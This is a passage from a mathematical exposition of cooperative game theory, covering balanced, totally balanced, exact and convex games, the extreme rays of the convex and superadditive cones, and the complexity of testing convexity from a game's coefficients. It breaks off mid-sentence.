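In this timetable, each pair is together half the time, and the three players are never all together. For the three-player family, the left-hand side is 3a/2 + 1 − 3a = 1 − 3a/2, so the inequality holds exactly when a ≤ 2/3. The other inequalities give only a ≤ 1 and 1 ≥ 0. For 2/3 < a ≤ 1, the game is superadditive but has an empty core.

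Balancedness sets no lower limit on a, because it compares timetables only with v(N). So a non-empty core does not imply superadditivity either, as the case a = −1 showed.

### Totally balanced games

A game is totally balanced if every subgame has a non-empty core. This rules out harmful mergers. If S and T are disjoint and x is a core division of the subgame on S∪T, then

v(S∪T) = x(S) + x(T) ≥ v(S) + v(T).

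The three-player family is totally balanced for 0 ≤ a ≤ 2/3. With three players, any superadditive game with a non-empty core is totally balanced, but this is not always true with four. For example, let players 1, 2 and 3 play the majority game, and let player 4 add nothing except when joining all three, which raises the worth from 1 to 3/2. This game is superadditive and has (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 0) in its core, but the subgame on the first three players has an empty core.

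Totally balanced games arise naturally in economics. Shapley and Shubik proved that they are exactly the games that come from markets in which traders exchange goods and have continuous concave utility functions measured in money. Kroupa and Studený also cite a theorem of Ehud Kalai and Eitan Zemel, by which a game is totally balanced exactly when it is the minimum of finitely many additive games:

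v(S) = the smallest x(S) among a finite list of payoff vectors x.

If v has this form, then for each coalition R, the vector with the smallest total over R gives a core division of the subgame on R when restricted to R. Conversely, if every subgame has a core division, we can choose one for each subgame and extend it by giving every outsider a very large amount. Then v is the minimum of the resulting additive games. Kroupa and Studený's example is three times the family's game with a = 2/3, so each pair is worth 2 and all three players together are worth 3. It is the minimum of the four vectors (1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 0), (2, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 2).

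A game v that is not totally balanced can be made so by replacing each v(S) with the most that S could earn by dividing its members' time among its subcoalitions. Azrieli and Lehrer call the result the totally balanced cover of v. It is the smallest totally balanced game that is at least v on every coalition. For the majority game, the cover raises the value of N from 1 to 3/2.

### Exact games

A game is exact if, for every coalition S, some core division gives S exactly v(S). David Schmeidler introduced the concept in 1972. Every exact game is totally balanced, because a core division with x(R) = v(R), restricted to R, is a core division of the subgame on R. Every convex game is exact, because S receives its worth in any marginal vector for which its members arrive first.

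At a = 0.6, the game in the three-player family is totally balanced but not exact. No player can receive more than 1 − a = 0.4 in the core, so each player must receive at least 0.2, although it is worth 0 alone.

Studený and Kratochvíl (2025), in *Combinatorial description of facets of the cone of exact games*, explain what the distinction means for lower probabilities, which avoid sure loss if they are balanced games and are coherent if they are exact ones. Suppose a detective thinks that any two of three suspects include the burglar with probability at least 0.6, and gives 0 as the lower bound for each suspect alone. Some probability distribution satisfies all these bounds, but the bounds for single suspects are too low, because the bounds for pairs imply that each suspect is guilty with probability at least 0.2. If the detective had said 0.8 for each pair, no probability distribution would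 satisfy the bounds.

An exact game that is not convex needs at least four players. Studený and Kratochvíl's example has v(N) = 4, v(123) = 3, and a worth of 2 for the other triples and for the pairs 12, 13 and 23. All other coalitions are worth 0. The four vectors

(1, 1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 0, 0), (2, 0, 2, 0), (0, 2, 2, 0)

are in the core, and for every coalition at least one of them gives it exactly its worth. The game is not convex, because v(12) + v(13) = 4 while v(123) + v(1) = 3.

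Without player 4, the vectors are those of the earlier three-player example, whose totals are 3, 4, 4 and 4. Player 4 receives the difference between each total and the largest, so all four totals equal v(N) and all four vectors are core divisions. Adding one player in the same way turns any totally balanced game into a subgame of an exact game. A subgame of an exact game therefore need not be exact.

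Azrieli and Lehrer proved that a game is convex exactly when all its subgames are exact. Every subgame of a convex game is convex and hence exact. For the converse, take any S and T and a core division x of the subgame on S∪T with x(S∩T) = v(S∩T). Then

v(S) + v(T) ≤ x(S) + x(T) = x(S∪T) + x(S∩T) = v(S∪T) + v(S∩T).

A game is convex if and only if all its subgames are exact, just as it is totally balanced if and only if all its subgames are balanced. Exact three-player games are therefore always convex, because their two-player subgames are superadditive and hence exact.

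### From positive to superadditive games

Every positive game is convex, every convex game is exact, every exact game is totally balanced, and every totally balanced game is superadditive. None of the converses holds. In the three-player family, the game with a = 0.4 is convex but not positive, the game with a = 0.6 is totally balanced but not exact, and the game with a = 1 is superadditive but not totally balanced. The four-player game above is exact but not convex.

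All classes in the chain require a ≥ 0. They have different upper limits because their inequalities count the pairs differently.

| Class | Sum that sets the upper limit | In the family | Range of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | m(123) | 1 − 3a | 0 to 1/3 |
| Convex, exact | m(12) + m(123) | 1 − 2a | 0 to 1/2 |
| Totally balanced | ½[m(12) + m(13) + m(23)] + m(123) | 1 − 3a/2 | 0 to 2/3 |
| Superadditive | m(12) + m(13) + m(123) | 1 − a | 0 to 1 |

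The more weight the pairs have in a sum, the more negative the coefficient of N can be. None of the sums in the table has a negative weight or includes the coefficient of a one-player coalition.

### Why the weights are never negative

Suppose a class of games consists of all solutions of some inequalities of the form

Σ α(S)v(S) ≥ 0, with the sum over all non-empty S,

and that it contains all additive games and all unanimity games. Writing v as Σ m(T)u_T turns each inequality into

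Σ β(T)m(T) ≥ 0, where β(T) = Σ α(S) over all S ⊇ T.

The weight β(T) is the value of the original left-hand side for the game u_T. Since u_T belongs to the class, β(T) ≥ 0. For a single player i, the game −u_{i} is additive and also belongs to the class, so −β({i}) ≥ 0 and therefore β({i}) = 0. Kroupa and Studený use both steps for balanced, totally balanced and exact games, and the same argument applies to superadditive, convex and k-monotone games.

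Conversely, suppose a class of games is defined by requiring certain weighted sums of the coefficients to be non-negative. If the weights are non-negative, and zero for single players, the class contains all additive and unanimity games. The smallest such class is the class of almost positive games. As with superadditivity, raising the coefficient of a coalition of two or more players keeps a game in any of these classes.

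Monotone games show why the additive games matter. An additive game in which a player has a negative private income is not monotone, because monotonicity requires v(i) ≥ 0 for every player i. This inequality puts a weight of 1 on the coefficient of a single player.

The next table extends the earlier counts of inequalities to exact, totally balanced and balanced games. The figures for exact and balanced games come from Kroupa and Studený, and those for totally balanced games follow from their list of balanced collections.

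| Class | Three players | Four players |
|---|---|---|
| Almost positive | 4 | 11 |
| Convex | 6 | 24 |
| Exact | 6 | 44 |
| Totally balanced | 7 | 40 |
| Superadditive | 6 | 25 |
| Non-empty core | 5 | 41 |

The inequalities for exactness resemble those for balancedness. Csoka, Herings and Koczy, in *Balancedness conditions for exact games*, proved that a game is exact exactly when the Bondareva–Shapley inequality still holds if one of the weights may be negative. It must hold in an exact game because one can choose a core division that gives the coalition with the negative weight exactly its worth. For example, weights of 1 on {1, 3} and {2, 3} and −1 on {3} count each of three players once, and give

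v(13) + v(23) − v(3) ≤ v(N),

which is a convexity inequality.

With four players, exactness keeps only 12 of the 24 convexity inequalities: those in which i and j meet either nobody else or both of the others. It replaces the 12 inequalities of the form m(ij) + m(ijk) ≥ 0 with 32 weaker ones, such as

m(12) + m(13) + m(23) + 2m(123) ≥ 0.

In the four-player example, the pairs 12, 13 and 23 have coefficient 2, the triple 123 has −3, the whole group has 1, and all other coefficients are 0. The sum above is 6 − 6 = 0, but m(12) + m(123) = 2 − 3 = −1.

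Exactness also has a symmetry that total balancedness lacks. Suppose we replace v(S) by v(N∖S) − v(N), as in the duality for convex games. Reversing the signs of the payoffs turns core divisions of v into core divisions of the new game, so balanced games stay balanced and exact games stay exact. Totally balanced games may not stay totally balanced. In the three-player example with pairs worth 2, the new game gives −1 to single players and −3 to pairs, so two players lose 1 by merging. Kroupa and Studený conjectured that a game is exact if both it and its counterpart are totally balanced. This is true for up to five players, but Studený and Kratochvíl disproved the general conjecture in *Facets of the cone of exact games* (2021).

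### The cone of balanced games

Garcia-Segador, Grabisch and Miranda (2025), in *On the set of balanced games*, give a complete description of the cone of games with a non-empty core. Each minimal balanced collection other than {N} defines a facet, so none of the Bondareva–Shapley inequalities for these collections is redundant. The only games that lie in the cone together with their negatives are the additive ones. After zero-normalization, the cone has two kinds of extreme rays:

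- for each coalition S of two or more players other than N, the game worth −1 for S and 0 for every other coalition;
- for each player i, the game worth 1 for every coalition of two or more players that contains i, and 0 for the others.

There are 2ⁿ − 2 of these rays in total, or 14 for four players, compared with 41 facets.

The rays generate every zero-normalized game v that has a core division x. Since no xᵢ is negative, the payoffs can serve as weights in a sum of the games of the second kind. This sum gives every coalition S of two or more players the worth x(S), which is at least v(S). Adding nonnegative multiples of games of the first kind then lowers each worth to v(S). The unanimity games lie in the cone but need not be extreme. With three players, for example, u₁₂ is the sum of the second-kind game for player 1 and the first-kind game for {1, 3}.

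Garcia-Segador and colleagues also study the balanced games with non-negative worths and v(N) = 1. These form a bounded polyhedron whose vertices are exactly the balanced games with all worths equal to 0 or 1. In each of these 0-1 games, some player belongs to every coalition worth 1. There are 19 vertices for three players, 471 for four and 162,631 for five. At one vertex, only {1} and N are worth 1. The only division in this game's core gives player 1 everything, but the game is not superadditive, because player 1 is worth 1 alone and 0 together with player 2. If the games must also be monotone, the four-player polyhedron has 9,002 vertices, most of which have some worths other than 0 and 1.

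If a minimal balanced collection has n members, every game on its facet has exactly one core division, because each of the n coalitions must receive exactly its worth, and these conditions determine all n payoffs. With three players, the three pairs form such a collection. The game with a = 2/3 in the three-player family lies on that collection's facet, and its only core division is the equal one.

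One reason to study the cone is to find a division for games with an empty core. *On the closest balanced game* (2026) looks for the nearest game with a nonempty core, keeping v(N) fixed because that is the amount the players have to divide. For the majority game, the total worth of the three pairs must fall from 3 to 2. The change with the smallest squared distance lowers each pair's worth to 2/3, which gives the family's game with a = 2/3 and an equal division.

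## The extreme convex and superadditive games

We can use a list of inequalities to check whether a given game is convex. But to build convex games or prove something about all of them, it is more useful to know the simplest ones and write the others as sums of these.

If a game and its negative are both convex, the game is additive, and the only zero-normalized additive game is the zero game. Since the cone of zero-normalized convex games is also defined by finitely many linear inequalities, it has finitely many extreme rays, and every game in it is a sum of non-negative multiples of games on these rays. The same holds for superadditive games. We call the non-zero games on these rays extreme. A linear inequality that holds for the extreme games therefore holds for the whole cone. If an extreme game v is the sum of two games w and w′ in the cone, then w and w′ are multiples of v.

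A game in the cone is extreme exactly when the inequalities it satisfies with equality determine it up to a factor. If v = w + w′, with w and w′ in the cone, then every inequality that holds with equality for v also does so for w and w′, because two non-negative numbers that add up to zero are both zero.

### Unanimity games are extreme in both cones

In a zero-normalized superadditive game, every worth lies between 0 and v(N). Suppose v takes only the values 0 and 1, with v(N) = 1, and v = w + w′, where w and w′ are also zero-normalized and superadditive. If v(S) = 0, then w(S) and w′(S) are both 0. If v(S) = 1, then w(S) + w′(S) = w(N) + w′(N) = 1. Since w(S) ≤ w(N) and w′(S) ≤ w′(N), it follows that w(S) = w(N). Hence w = w(N)v, and v is extreme. Jean Derks gives this argument in a survey chapter of Peters and Vrieze (1987), *Surveys in game theory and related topics*.

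It applies to every unanimity game u_T on two or more players. These games are also convex, and since every convex game is superadditive, they are extreme among the convex games as well. These 2ⁿ − n − 1 unanimity games generate the zero-normalized positive games, with the coefficients as weights, but the larger cones of convex and superadditive games have additional extreme rays.

### Three players

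Let v be a zero-normalized convex game with three players. If m(123) ≥ 0, all its coefficients are non-negative, so v is a non-negative combination of unanimity games. If m(123) = −c with c > 0, convexity requires each pair to have a coefficient of at least c. Subtracting c times the shared machine game |S| − 1, whose coefficients are 1 for pairs and −1 for the triple, makes the triple's coefficient 0 and keeps those of the pairs non-negative. The remainder is therefore a non-negative combination of u₁₂, u₁₃ and u₂₃.

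The four unanimity games and the game |S| − 1 therefore generate the cone. The last is extreme because it satisfies m(ij) + m(123) = 0 for each pair, and these three equalities leave only one coefficient free.

For example, zero-normalizing the earlier bankruptcy game with claims of 100, 200 and 300 gives 100(|S| − 1) + 100u₂₃(S).

Unlike the Möbius coefficients, these weights are not always unique. There are five rays in a space of four dimensions, and they satisfy

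u₁₂ + u₁₃ + u₂₃ = u_N + (|S| − 1),

since both sides give 1 to each pair and 3 to N. The game with a = 0.4 in the three-player family, for instance, is 0.2 times the three pair games plus 0.2 times |S| − 1, but also 0.2 times u_N plus 0.4 times |S| − 1.

The zero-normalized superadditive three-player games with v(N) = 1 form a cube whose coordinates are the worths of the three pairs. Its eight corners are the extreme games, one for each way of assigning a worth of 0 or 1 to every pair.

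| Pairs worth 1 | Number of games | Game | m(123) | Convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | u_N | 1 | yes |
| One | 3 | unanimity game on that pair | 0 | yes |
| Two | 3 | one seller and two buyers | −1 | no |
| All three | 1 | majority game | −2 | no |

Half of |S| − 1 is worth 1/2 for every pair and lies at the centre of the cube. It is an extreme convex game, but among superadditive games it splits:

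|S| − 1 = majority game + u_N.

Each pair gets 1 + 0, and N gets 1 + 1. The centre of the cube is the midpoint of all four long diagonals, so there are three more splits of this kind. Derks uses the one that adds u₂₃ to the game where the pairs 12 and 13 are worth 1. None of these splits is possible within the convex cone, because each includes a game that is not convex.

### Four players and more

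Shapley found the 37 extreme convex games for four players in 1971, and 11 of them are unanimity games. *Many Rays of the Submodular Cone* (Loho, Padrol and Poullot, 2025) sorts the 37 games by the shape of their cores. There are seven shapes, up to renaming the players and reflecting the core. In the examples below, coalitions not mentioned are worth 0.

| Core | Number of games | Example |
|---|---|---|
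| Segment | 6 | u₁₂ |
| Triangle | 8 | u₁₂₃ |
| Tetrahedron | 2 | u_N |
| Octahedron | 1 | triples worth 1, N worth 2 |
| Square pyramid | 6 | triples and one pair worth 1, N worth 2 |
| Solid with 7 vertices | 8 | three triples worth 1, N worth 2 |
| Solid with 13 vertices | 6 | five pairs worth 1, triples worth 2, N worth 4 |

The reflections come from the duality that turns u_N into the game |S| − 1. This duality maps the cone of convex games onto itself, so it sends extreme games to extreme games.

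There are 117,978 extreme games for five players, and only 26 of them are unanimity games. For six players, Loho and colleagues cite Csirmaz and Csirmaz's estimate that there are between 10¹³ and 10²⁰. Csirmaz and Csirmaz computed more than 360 billion of them and regard an exact count as impossible. The six-player cone has only 240 facets, so anyone who wants to work with all six-player convex games has to use the inequalities that define the cone.

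These counts come from research on submodular functions. They also apply to convex games because changing a function's sign maps the rays of one cone to the rays of the other. Researchers on submodular functions disregard additive functions when they count rays, which has the same effect as zero-normalizing.

### Bounds for any number of players

Loho and colleagues prove that, for large n, the number of extreme convex games lies between

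2^(2^(n−2)) and n^(2^n).

The upper bound follows from the number of facets. Slicing the zero-normalized cone gives a polytope of dimension 2ⁿ − n − 2, with one vertex for each ray and one facet for each of the n(n − 1)/2 · 2^(n−2) pairwise-difference inequalities. A polytope of dimension d with f facets has at most 2C(f, ⌊d/2⌋) vertices. For four players the bound is 85,008 rays, far above the actual 37.

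For the lower bound they combine two extreme games for n players into one for n + 1. They work with polytopes, but the idea is easy to state for games. Let z be the additional player, and describe a game v on n + 1 players by two games on the other n:

v₀(S) = v(S) and v₁(S) = v(S∪{z}) − v(z).

The game v is convex exactly when v₀ and v₁ are convex and every player adds at least as much to each coalition in v₁ as in v₀.

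Take two extreme games p and q for n players, and positive numbers λ and μ. Let v₀ be λp, and let v₁ be μq plus the smallest private incomes that satisfy the last condition. For each player i, the condition then holds with equality for at least one coalition. If the ratio of λ to μ makes it hold with equality, for some i, for two coalitions to which i adds different amounts, then v is extreme. To see this, suppose v = w + w′. Because p and q are extreme, the two games that describe w are multiples of p and q, apart from private incomes. The equalities determine the private incomes, and the additional equality determines the ratio of the multiples, so w is a multiple of v.

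For example, let p = u₁₂₃ and let q be |S| − 1 on the same three players, with λ = μ = 1. In both games, a player adds 0 to the empty coalition and 1 to the coalition of the other two players, so the additional equality holds and no private incomes are needed. The result is the four-player game max(0, |S| − 2), whose core is the octahedron. If p and q are exchanged, the construction fails for every ratio.

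Because the order matters, Loho and colleagues look for families in which every ordered pair of games works, including each game paired with itself. They prove that the new games then form such a family too, so its size is squared with each additional player. A family of 11 four-player games, for instance, gives 121 for five players and 14,641 for six. A computer search found a family of 656 games for five players, which gives at least

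656^(2^(n−5))

extreme games for n ≥ 5. This is more than 2^(2^(n−2)), which equals 256^(2^(n−5)).

For six players the lower bound is only 430,336, far below the number already computed, but the bound is useful for its growth rate. The previous lower bound counted only extreme games whose core vertices have all coordinates equal to 0 or 1. With four players, 23 of the 37 extreme games are of this type after scaling, but Loho and colleagues show that their share tends to zero as n grows.

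### Two tests for extremality

Extreme games are too numerous to list, but one can still test a single game. The test of Studený and Kroupa starts from the vertices of the core. Zero-normalize the game, write the vertices as the rows of a table, and replace the entries by unknowns subject to two rules:

- Every entry that was 0 remains 0.
- If a coalition receives exactly its worth at two vertices, the unknowns must give it equal totals in those two rows.

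The original table always satisfies both rules. The game is extreme exactly when every other solution is a multiple of it.

For |S| − 1 with three players, the vertices are (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). By the first rule, the unknown rows are

(0, p, q), (r, 0, s) and (t, u, 0).

Players 1 and 2 receive exactly 1 in the first two rows, so p = r. Similarly, the pair {1, 3} gives q = t and {2, 3} gives s = u. All three rows must give N the same total, so p + q = p + s = q + s. All the unknowns are therefore equal, and the game is extreme.

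At a = 0.4 the core has six vertices. Each pair receives exactly its worth at only two of them, the ones where its members arrive before the third player. We can choose the worths of the three pairs and of N freely, and these four numbers determine the rest of the table. The solution space therefore has four dimensions, so the game is not extreme.

Joachim Rosenmüller and Hans-Günther Weidner had already published a general test in 1974. It describes a game from below, as a maximum of additive games from which a constant has been subtracted. For each coalition T, let zᵢ = v(T) − v(T∖{i}) for the members of T and 0 for everyone else, and choose the constant z₀ so that

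l(S) = z(S) − z₀

equals v(T) at S = T. In a zero-normalized convex game, l(S) is never above v(S). When players leave T one after another, each departure costs at most zᵢ, so l(S) ≤ v(S∩T) ≤ v(S). The game is therefore the maximum of these functions.

For the three-player game |S| − 1, two functions are enough, because v(S) is the larger of 0 and the sum of zᵢ over the players i in S, minus z₀, where every z is 1. We again replace the numbers with unknowns, but the test keeps the zero function at zero. Both functions give each single player the correct worth, so they must remain equal there, and zᵢ − z₀ = 0 for each i. All four unknowns are therefore equal, which confirms that the game is extreme.

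Studený and Kroupa prefer the core-based test because the vertices of the core have a clear geometric meaning. Grabisch and Kroupa also call it easier to use, though Kroupa co-wrote both papers. However, the test can involve more unknowns. In the table, the game with the square pyramid has a core with five vertices, but three shifted additive functions are enough.

Some games allow a much shorter calculation. Weidner and Rosenmüller (1973), in *A class of extreme convex set functions with finite carrier*, had studied games that depend on a total weight. Suppose that

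v(S) = max(0, w(S) − α),

where α is positive, single players are worth 0, and no player weighs more than w(N) − α. Such a game is extreme exactly when the equations x(T) = 0, one for each coalition T of weight exactly α, have only the solution x = 0.

With weights 2, 1, 1 and 1 and α = 3, the coalitions of weight 3 are {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 3, 4}. The first three equations make x₂, x₃ and x₄ equal to −x₁, and the last gives x₁ = 0, so the game is extreme. Its core is the solid with 7 vertices. If all n weights are 1 and α is a whole number k from 1 to n − 1, every coalition of k players has total 0. Swapping one member for an outsider leaves the total at 0, so all the xᵢ are equal and therefore 0. The games max(0, |S| − k) are thus extreme for any number of players. They include u_N (k = n − 1) and the shared machine game (k = 1).

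Studený and Kroupa also recall Nguyen's 1978 test for games whose core vertices have only zeros and ones as coordinates. Such a game is extreme exactly when its non-null players cannot be split into two groups that gain nothing by cooperating with each other. By this test, max(0, |S| − 2) is extreme, but u₁₂ + u₃₄ is not, because its players split into {1, 2} and {3, 4}.

### Cores that cannot be split

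A convex game is determined by its core, and the core is additive on convex games, so if a convex game is a sum of convex games, its core is the sum of their cores. The core of an extreme convex game therefore cannot be written as a sum of such cores unless they are scaled and translated copies of it.

Studený and Kroupa show that every Minkowski summand of a convex game's core is also the core of a convex game. Each edge of a summand is parallel to an edge of the whole core, and moving along an edge of the core transfers an amount from one player to another. Any polytope whose edges all have this form is the core of a convex game. A convex game is therefore extreme exactly when its core is more than a single point and every Minkowski summand of the core is a point or a scaled and shifted copy of the core.

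This lets us recognize some extreme games by eye. A summand has the same edges as the whole, each multiplied by some factor between 0 and 1. The sides of a triangle must close up, so they all have the same factor. In an octahedron, any two triangles are connected by a chain of triangles with shared edges, so every edge has the same factor. The hexagon at a = 1/3 has no triangular faces, and it splits both into three segments and into two triangles pointing in opposite directions. These two decompositions are the two sides of the relation between the five three-player games.

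The criterion does not carry over to larger cones. Studený and Kroupa show this with the four-player game whose core has 13 vertices. With the players labelled so that {3, 4} is the only pair worth 0, this game is the sum of two exact games, each worth 1 for every triple and 2 for N. The pairs worth 1 are {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {2, 4} in the first game, and {1, 2} and {1, 4} in the second. Neither game is convex. Their cores have three and four vertices respectively, and the Minkowski sum of these cores is smaller than the core of the original game. That larger core cannot be split into a Minkowski sum, even though the game can be split into a sum of exact games.

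### What is known about extreme superadditive games

Superadditive games are less closely connected to the core, which may be empty. The early results, which Derks reviews, concern constant-sum games, in which v(S) + v(N∖S) = v(N) for every coalition S. Von Neumann and Morgenstern found that in the extreme superadditive constant-sum games with four players and v(N) = 1, every coalition has worth 0 or 1.

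In 1959 H. M. Gurk showed that with five players the worth 1/2 can also occur. An example is half of the game

v(S) = ⌊|S|/2⌋,

in which players work in pairs and each pair earns 1. To see why it is extreme, consider the sequence

{1, 2}, {3, 4}, {1, 5}, {2, 3}, {4, 5}, {1, 2}.

Each coalition is disjoint from the next, and the two worths of 1/2 add up to v(N) = 1. If the game is a weighted average of two superadditive games with v(N) = 1, the same equality must hold in both, so the worths along the sequence alternate between some number c and 1 − c. The sequence returns to {1, 2} after five steps, so c = 1 − c, which gives c = 1/2. Gurk proved that a constant-sum game with worths 0, 1/2 and 1 is extreme if every coalition worth 1/2 lies on such a loop with an odd number of steps. J. H. Griesmer proved the converse in the same year.

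Results about extreme constant-sum games can also be used to study other superadditive games. Adding a fictitious player turns any zero-normalized superadditive game with v(N) = 1 into a constant-sum game, if each coalition that contains this player is worth 1 minus the original worth of the players left out. R. D. Spinetto proved in 1971 that the original game is extreme exactly when the enlarged game is extreme among constant-sum games. Gurk's results for five players then let Spinetto list the extreme superadditive games for four players.

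In *Preliminaries*, the opening chapter of *Extreme Games and Their Solutions*, Rosenmüller (1977) introduces superadditive and convex games together as non-additive set functions. Rosenmüller's aim in the book is to represent games so that extremality becomes a property of the representation. This works for convex games when they are represented as the maximum of shifted additive functions. According to Derks, it had not yet worked for superadditive games by 1987.

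Derks's own result concerns what he calls essential coalitions, those that lose worth however they are split in two. If all essential coalitions of a zero-normalized superadditive game have the same worth, the game is extreme exactly when it does not split into two unrelated games on separate groups of players. The game ⌊|S|/2⌋ is therefore extreme for any n ≥ 2, since its essential coalitions are the pairs. With enough players, an extreme superadditive game can thus have arbitrarily many different worths.

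A four-player game from Spinetto's list shows that the result does not cover every extreme game. The pairs 12, 13, 23 and 34 and the triples 123 and 234 are worth 1/2, the triples 124 and 134 and the whole group are worth 1, and all other coalitions are worth 0. Both {1, 2} and {1, 2, 4} are essential, with different worths, yet the game is extreme. For example, adding player 3 to {1, 2} or player 1 to {2, 3} gains nothing, and equalities of this kind fix the ratios between all the positive worths. Derks described the general characterization as an open problem.

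## Testing convexity when a game is given by its coefficients

A game with 30 players has more than a billion worths. Given a complete table of them, we can test convexity quickly relative to the table's length, because there are only about n²/8 pairwise-difference inequalities per entry and each involves four worths. Deng and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, point out that this speed is of little use, because the table itself grows exponentially with the number of players.

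The question is more useful for games with a short description. If most coefficients are zero, a list of the nonzero ones describes the game completely, even with hundreds of players. We call a test efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of this list.

How hard a problem is depends on how the game is described. Deng and Papadimitriou give the example of a voting game in which each player has a weight and a coalition wins if it has more than half of the total weight. The n weights describe this game, and it is easy to tell from them whether the core is empty, but computing the Shapley value is as hard as counting the ways to pick numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total. The Shapley value is easy to compute from a list of coefficients, since one only has to divide each coefficient equally among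 the members of its coalition. But a voting game can have exponentially many non-zero coefficients.

### From worths to coefficients, one player at a time

Harsanyi's recursion subtracts from v(T) the coefficient of every smaller non-empty coalition inside T. Over all coalitions this takes 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1 subtractions. Kennes and Smets (2013), in *Computational Aspects of the Möbius Transform*, describe a much faster method, which deals with one player at a time:

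1. Start with the table of worths.
2. For every coalition that contains player 1, subtract the entry for the same coalition without player 1.
3. Do the same for players 2 to n, always using the latest table.

For the earlier bankruptcy game with claims of 100, 200 and 300, the tables are as follows.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 13 | 23 | 123 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worths | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
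| After player 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| After player 2 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| After player 3 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 | −100 |

The last row contains the coefficients. The method works because each worth v(S) contributes exactly once to the entry for a larger coalition T containing S. Its sign changes in the round of each player who is in T but not in S, which gives the factor (−1)^(|T|−|S|) in the inversion formula.

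After the rounds for the members of A, the entry for A∪S in the intermediate row is the difference Δ_A v(S). In the third row, the entries 100 and 0 for the coalitions 12 and 123 are therefore the two pairwise differences for players 1 and 2.

Each round changes half of the 2ⁿ entries, so the calculation takes n·2ⁿ⁻¹ subtractions, or n fewer if we skip subtracting v(∅) = 0. With ten players, it takes 5,110 subtractions instead of 57,002, and with twenty players about 10 million instead of 3.5 billion. Adding instead of subtracting turns coefficients back into worths. Kennes and Smets proved that no method consisting only of such rounds of additions needs fewer additions.

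*Advances in exact Bayesian structure discovery in Bayesian networks* (2012) describes a truncated version for problems in which only sets of up to k elements matter. Its running time is proportional to k·2ⁿ, so it still roughly doubles with each additional player. To avoid this, we have to work with the coefficients without writing out the table.

### Pairs only

A k-additive game has no non-zero coefficients for coalitions of more than k players. As Grabisch notes, it takes at most

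C(n, 1) + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, k)

numbers to describe, which for fixed k grows like nᵏ. With 30 players this is 465 numbers for k = 2, 4,525 for k = 3 and 31,930 for k = 4.

A 2-additive game is convex exactly when no pair of players has a negative coefficient, and the same condition determines whether it is superadditive and whether it is almost positive. With 30 players, we can therefore test convexity by checking the signs of 435 coefficients instead of about 117 billion inequalities.

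Deng and Papadimitriou study games of this kind on graphs. The players are cities, some of which are connected by highways, and a coalition earns the income from all highways between its members. The coefficient m(ij) is the income from the highway between i and j, which is negative if the highway loses money. The Shapley value gives each city half the income from its highways.

Surprisingly, it is much harder to tell whether such a game has a non-empty core, although this is a weaker property than convexity. Under the Shapley value φ, the members of S receive the full income from the highways inside S and half of the income from those that leave S. Hence

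φ(S) − v(S) = ½ · (total income from the highways between S and N∖S).

The core is non-empty exactly when this total, the weight of the cut between S and N∖S, is never negative. In that case, the Shapley value lies in the core. If the total is negative for some S, then v(S) + v(N∖S) > v(N), so the core is empty. For example, suppose the highways 12 and 13 each earn 2 and the highway 23 loses 1. The game is not convex, but its cuts have weights 4, 1 and 1, so the core contains the Shapley value (2, ½, ½). If the highway 23 loses 3 instead, the cut between city 2 and the other cities has weight 2 − 3 = −1, so the core is empty.

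Finding a negative cut is as hard as the maximum-cut problem, which is to decide whether the nodes of a network with non-negative weights can be split into two groups so that the links between them have total weight more than K. This problem is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for thousands of other problems for which no such method is known. To show this hardness, Deng and Papadimitriou reverse the signs of all weights and add two new nodes. They link each new node to all n old nodes, giving each link a weight C equal to the total weight of the original network, and they link the new nodes to each other with weight K − nC. A cut that does not separate the new nodes cannot be negative, because it contains at least two links of weight C. A cut that separates them contains exactly n such links, so its weight is K minus the weight of the corresponding cut in the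 original network.

If no highway loses money, even checking whether a given division x is in the core is easy. The division is in the core exactly when each highway's income can be split between the cities at its two ends so that city i receives xᵢ in total, and standard network-flow methods can determine whether such a split exists. Deng and Papadimitriou show that the flow method also works for larger coalitions if all coefficients are non-negative.

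### Triples

For a 3-additive game, the convexity inequality for i and j is

m(ij) + Σ m(ijk) ≥ 0, with the sum over all k in R.

Each player k adds m(ijk) to the left-hand side regardless of who else is in R. The sum is therefore smallest when R consists of exactly the players for whom m(ijk) is negative, and one inequality per pair is enough:

m(ij) ≥ Σ |m(ijk)|, with the sum over all k for which m(ijk) < 0.

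As an example, take four players with m(123) = −1, m(124) = −2, m(134) = 1 and m(234) = m(1234) = 0. The table shows each pair's coefficient and the amount it has to outweigh.

| Pair | m(ij) | Negative triples | Required | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 123, 124 | 3 | 0 |
| 13 | 2 | 123 | 1 | 1 |
| 14 | 2 | 124 | 2 | 0 |
| 23 | 1 | 123 | 1 | 0 |
| 24 | 2 | 124 | 2 | 0 |
| 34 | 1 | none | 0 | 1 |

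The game is convex. If m(12) were 2.5 instead of 3, one of the 24 inequalities would fail and the game would not be convex. Players 1 and 2 would still raise each other's contributions if just one of players 3 and 4 were present, and would lower them, by 0.5, only if both were.

We can also build the game from the last column. The three-player shared machine game has coefficient 1 for each pair and −1 for the triple. We use one copy of it for players 1, 2 and 3 and two copies for players 1, 2 and 4. These copies account for the triples' negative coefficients and the required part of each pair's coefficient. The remainder is u₁₃ + u₃₄ + u₁₃₄. The worth of the whole group is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, which equals the sum of all the coefficients.

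Billionnet and Minoux (1985), in *Maximizing a supermodular pseudoboolean function*, studied these games as cubic polynomials in 0-1 variables. They found a polynomial-time algorithm for maximizing these polynomials, and so for finding the coalition with the highest worth.

### Why coalitions of four change everything

Write x_k = 1 if player k belongs to R and x_k = 0 if not. In a 4-additive game the convexity inequality for i and j becomes

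m(ij) + Σ m(ijk)x_k + Σ m(ijkl)x_k x_l ≥ 0,

with the sums over all players k and all pairs k, l other than i and j. To test it, we need the minimum of a quadratic function of 0-1 variables. We can no longer decide about each player separately, because whether k lowers the sum may depend on whether l is present.

The maximum-cut problem fits into this inequality. Take a network whose links have weights c(kl) ≥ 0, let d_k be the total weight of the links at node k, and add two players, 1 and 2, to the nodes. Let

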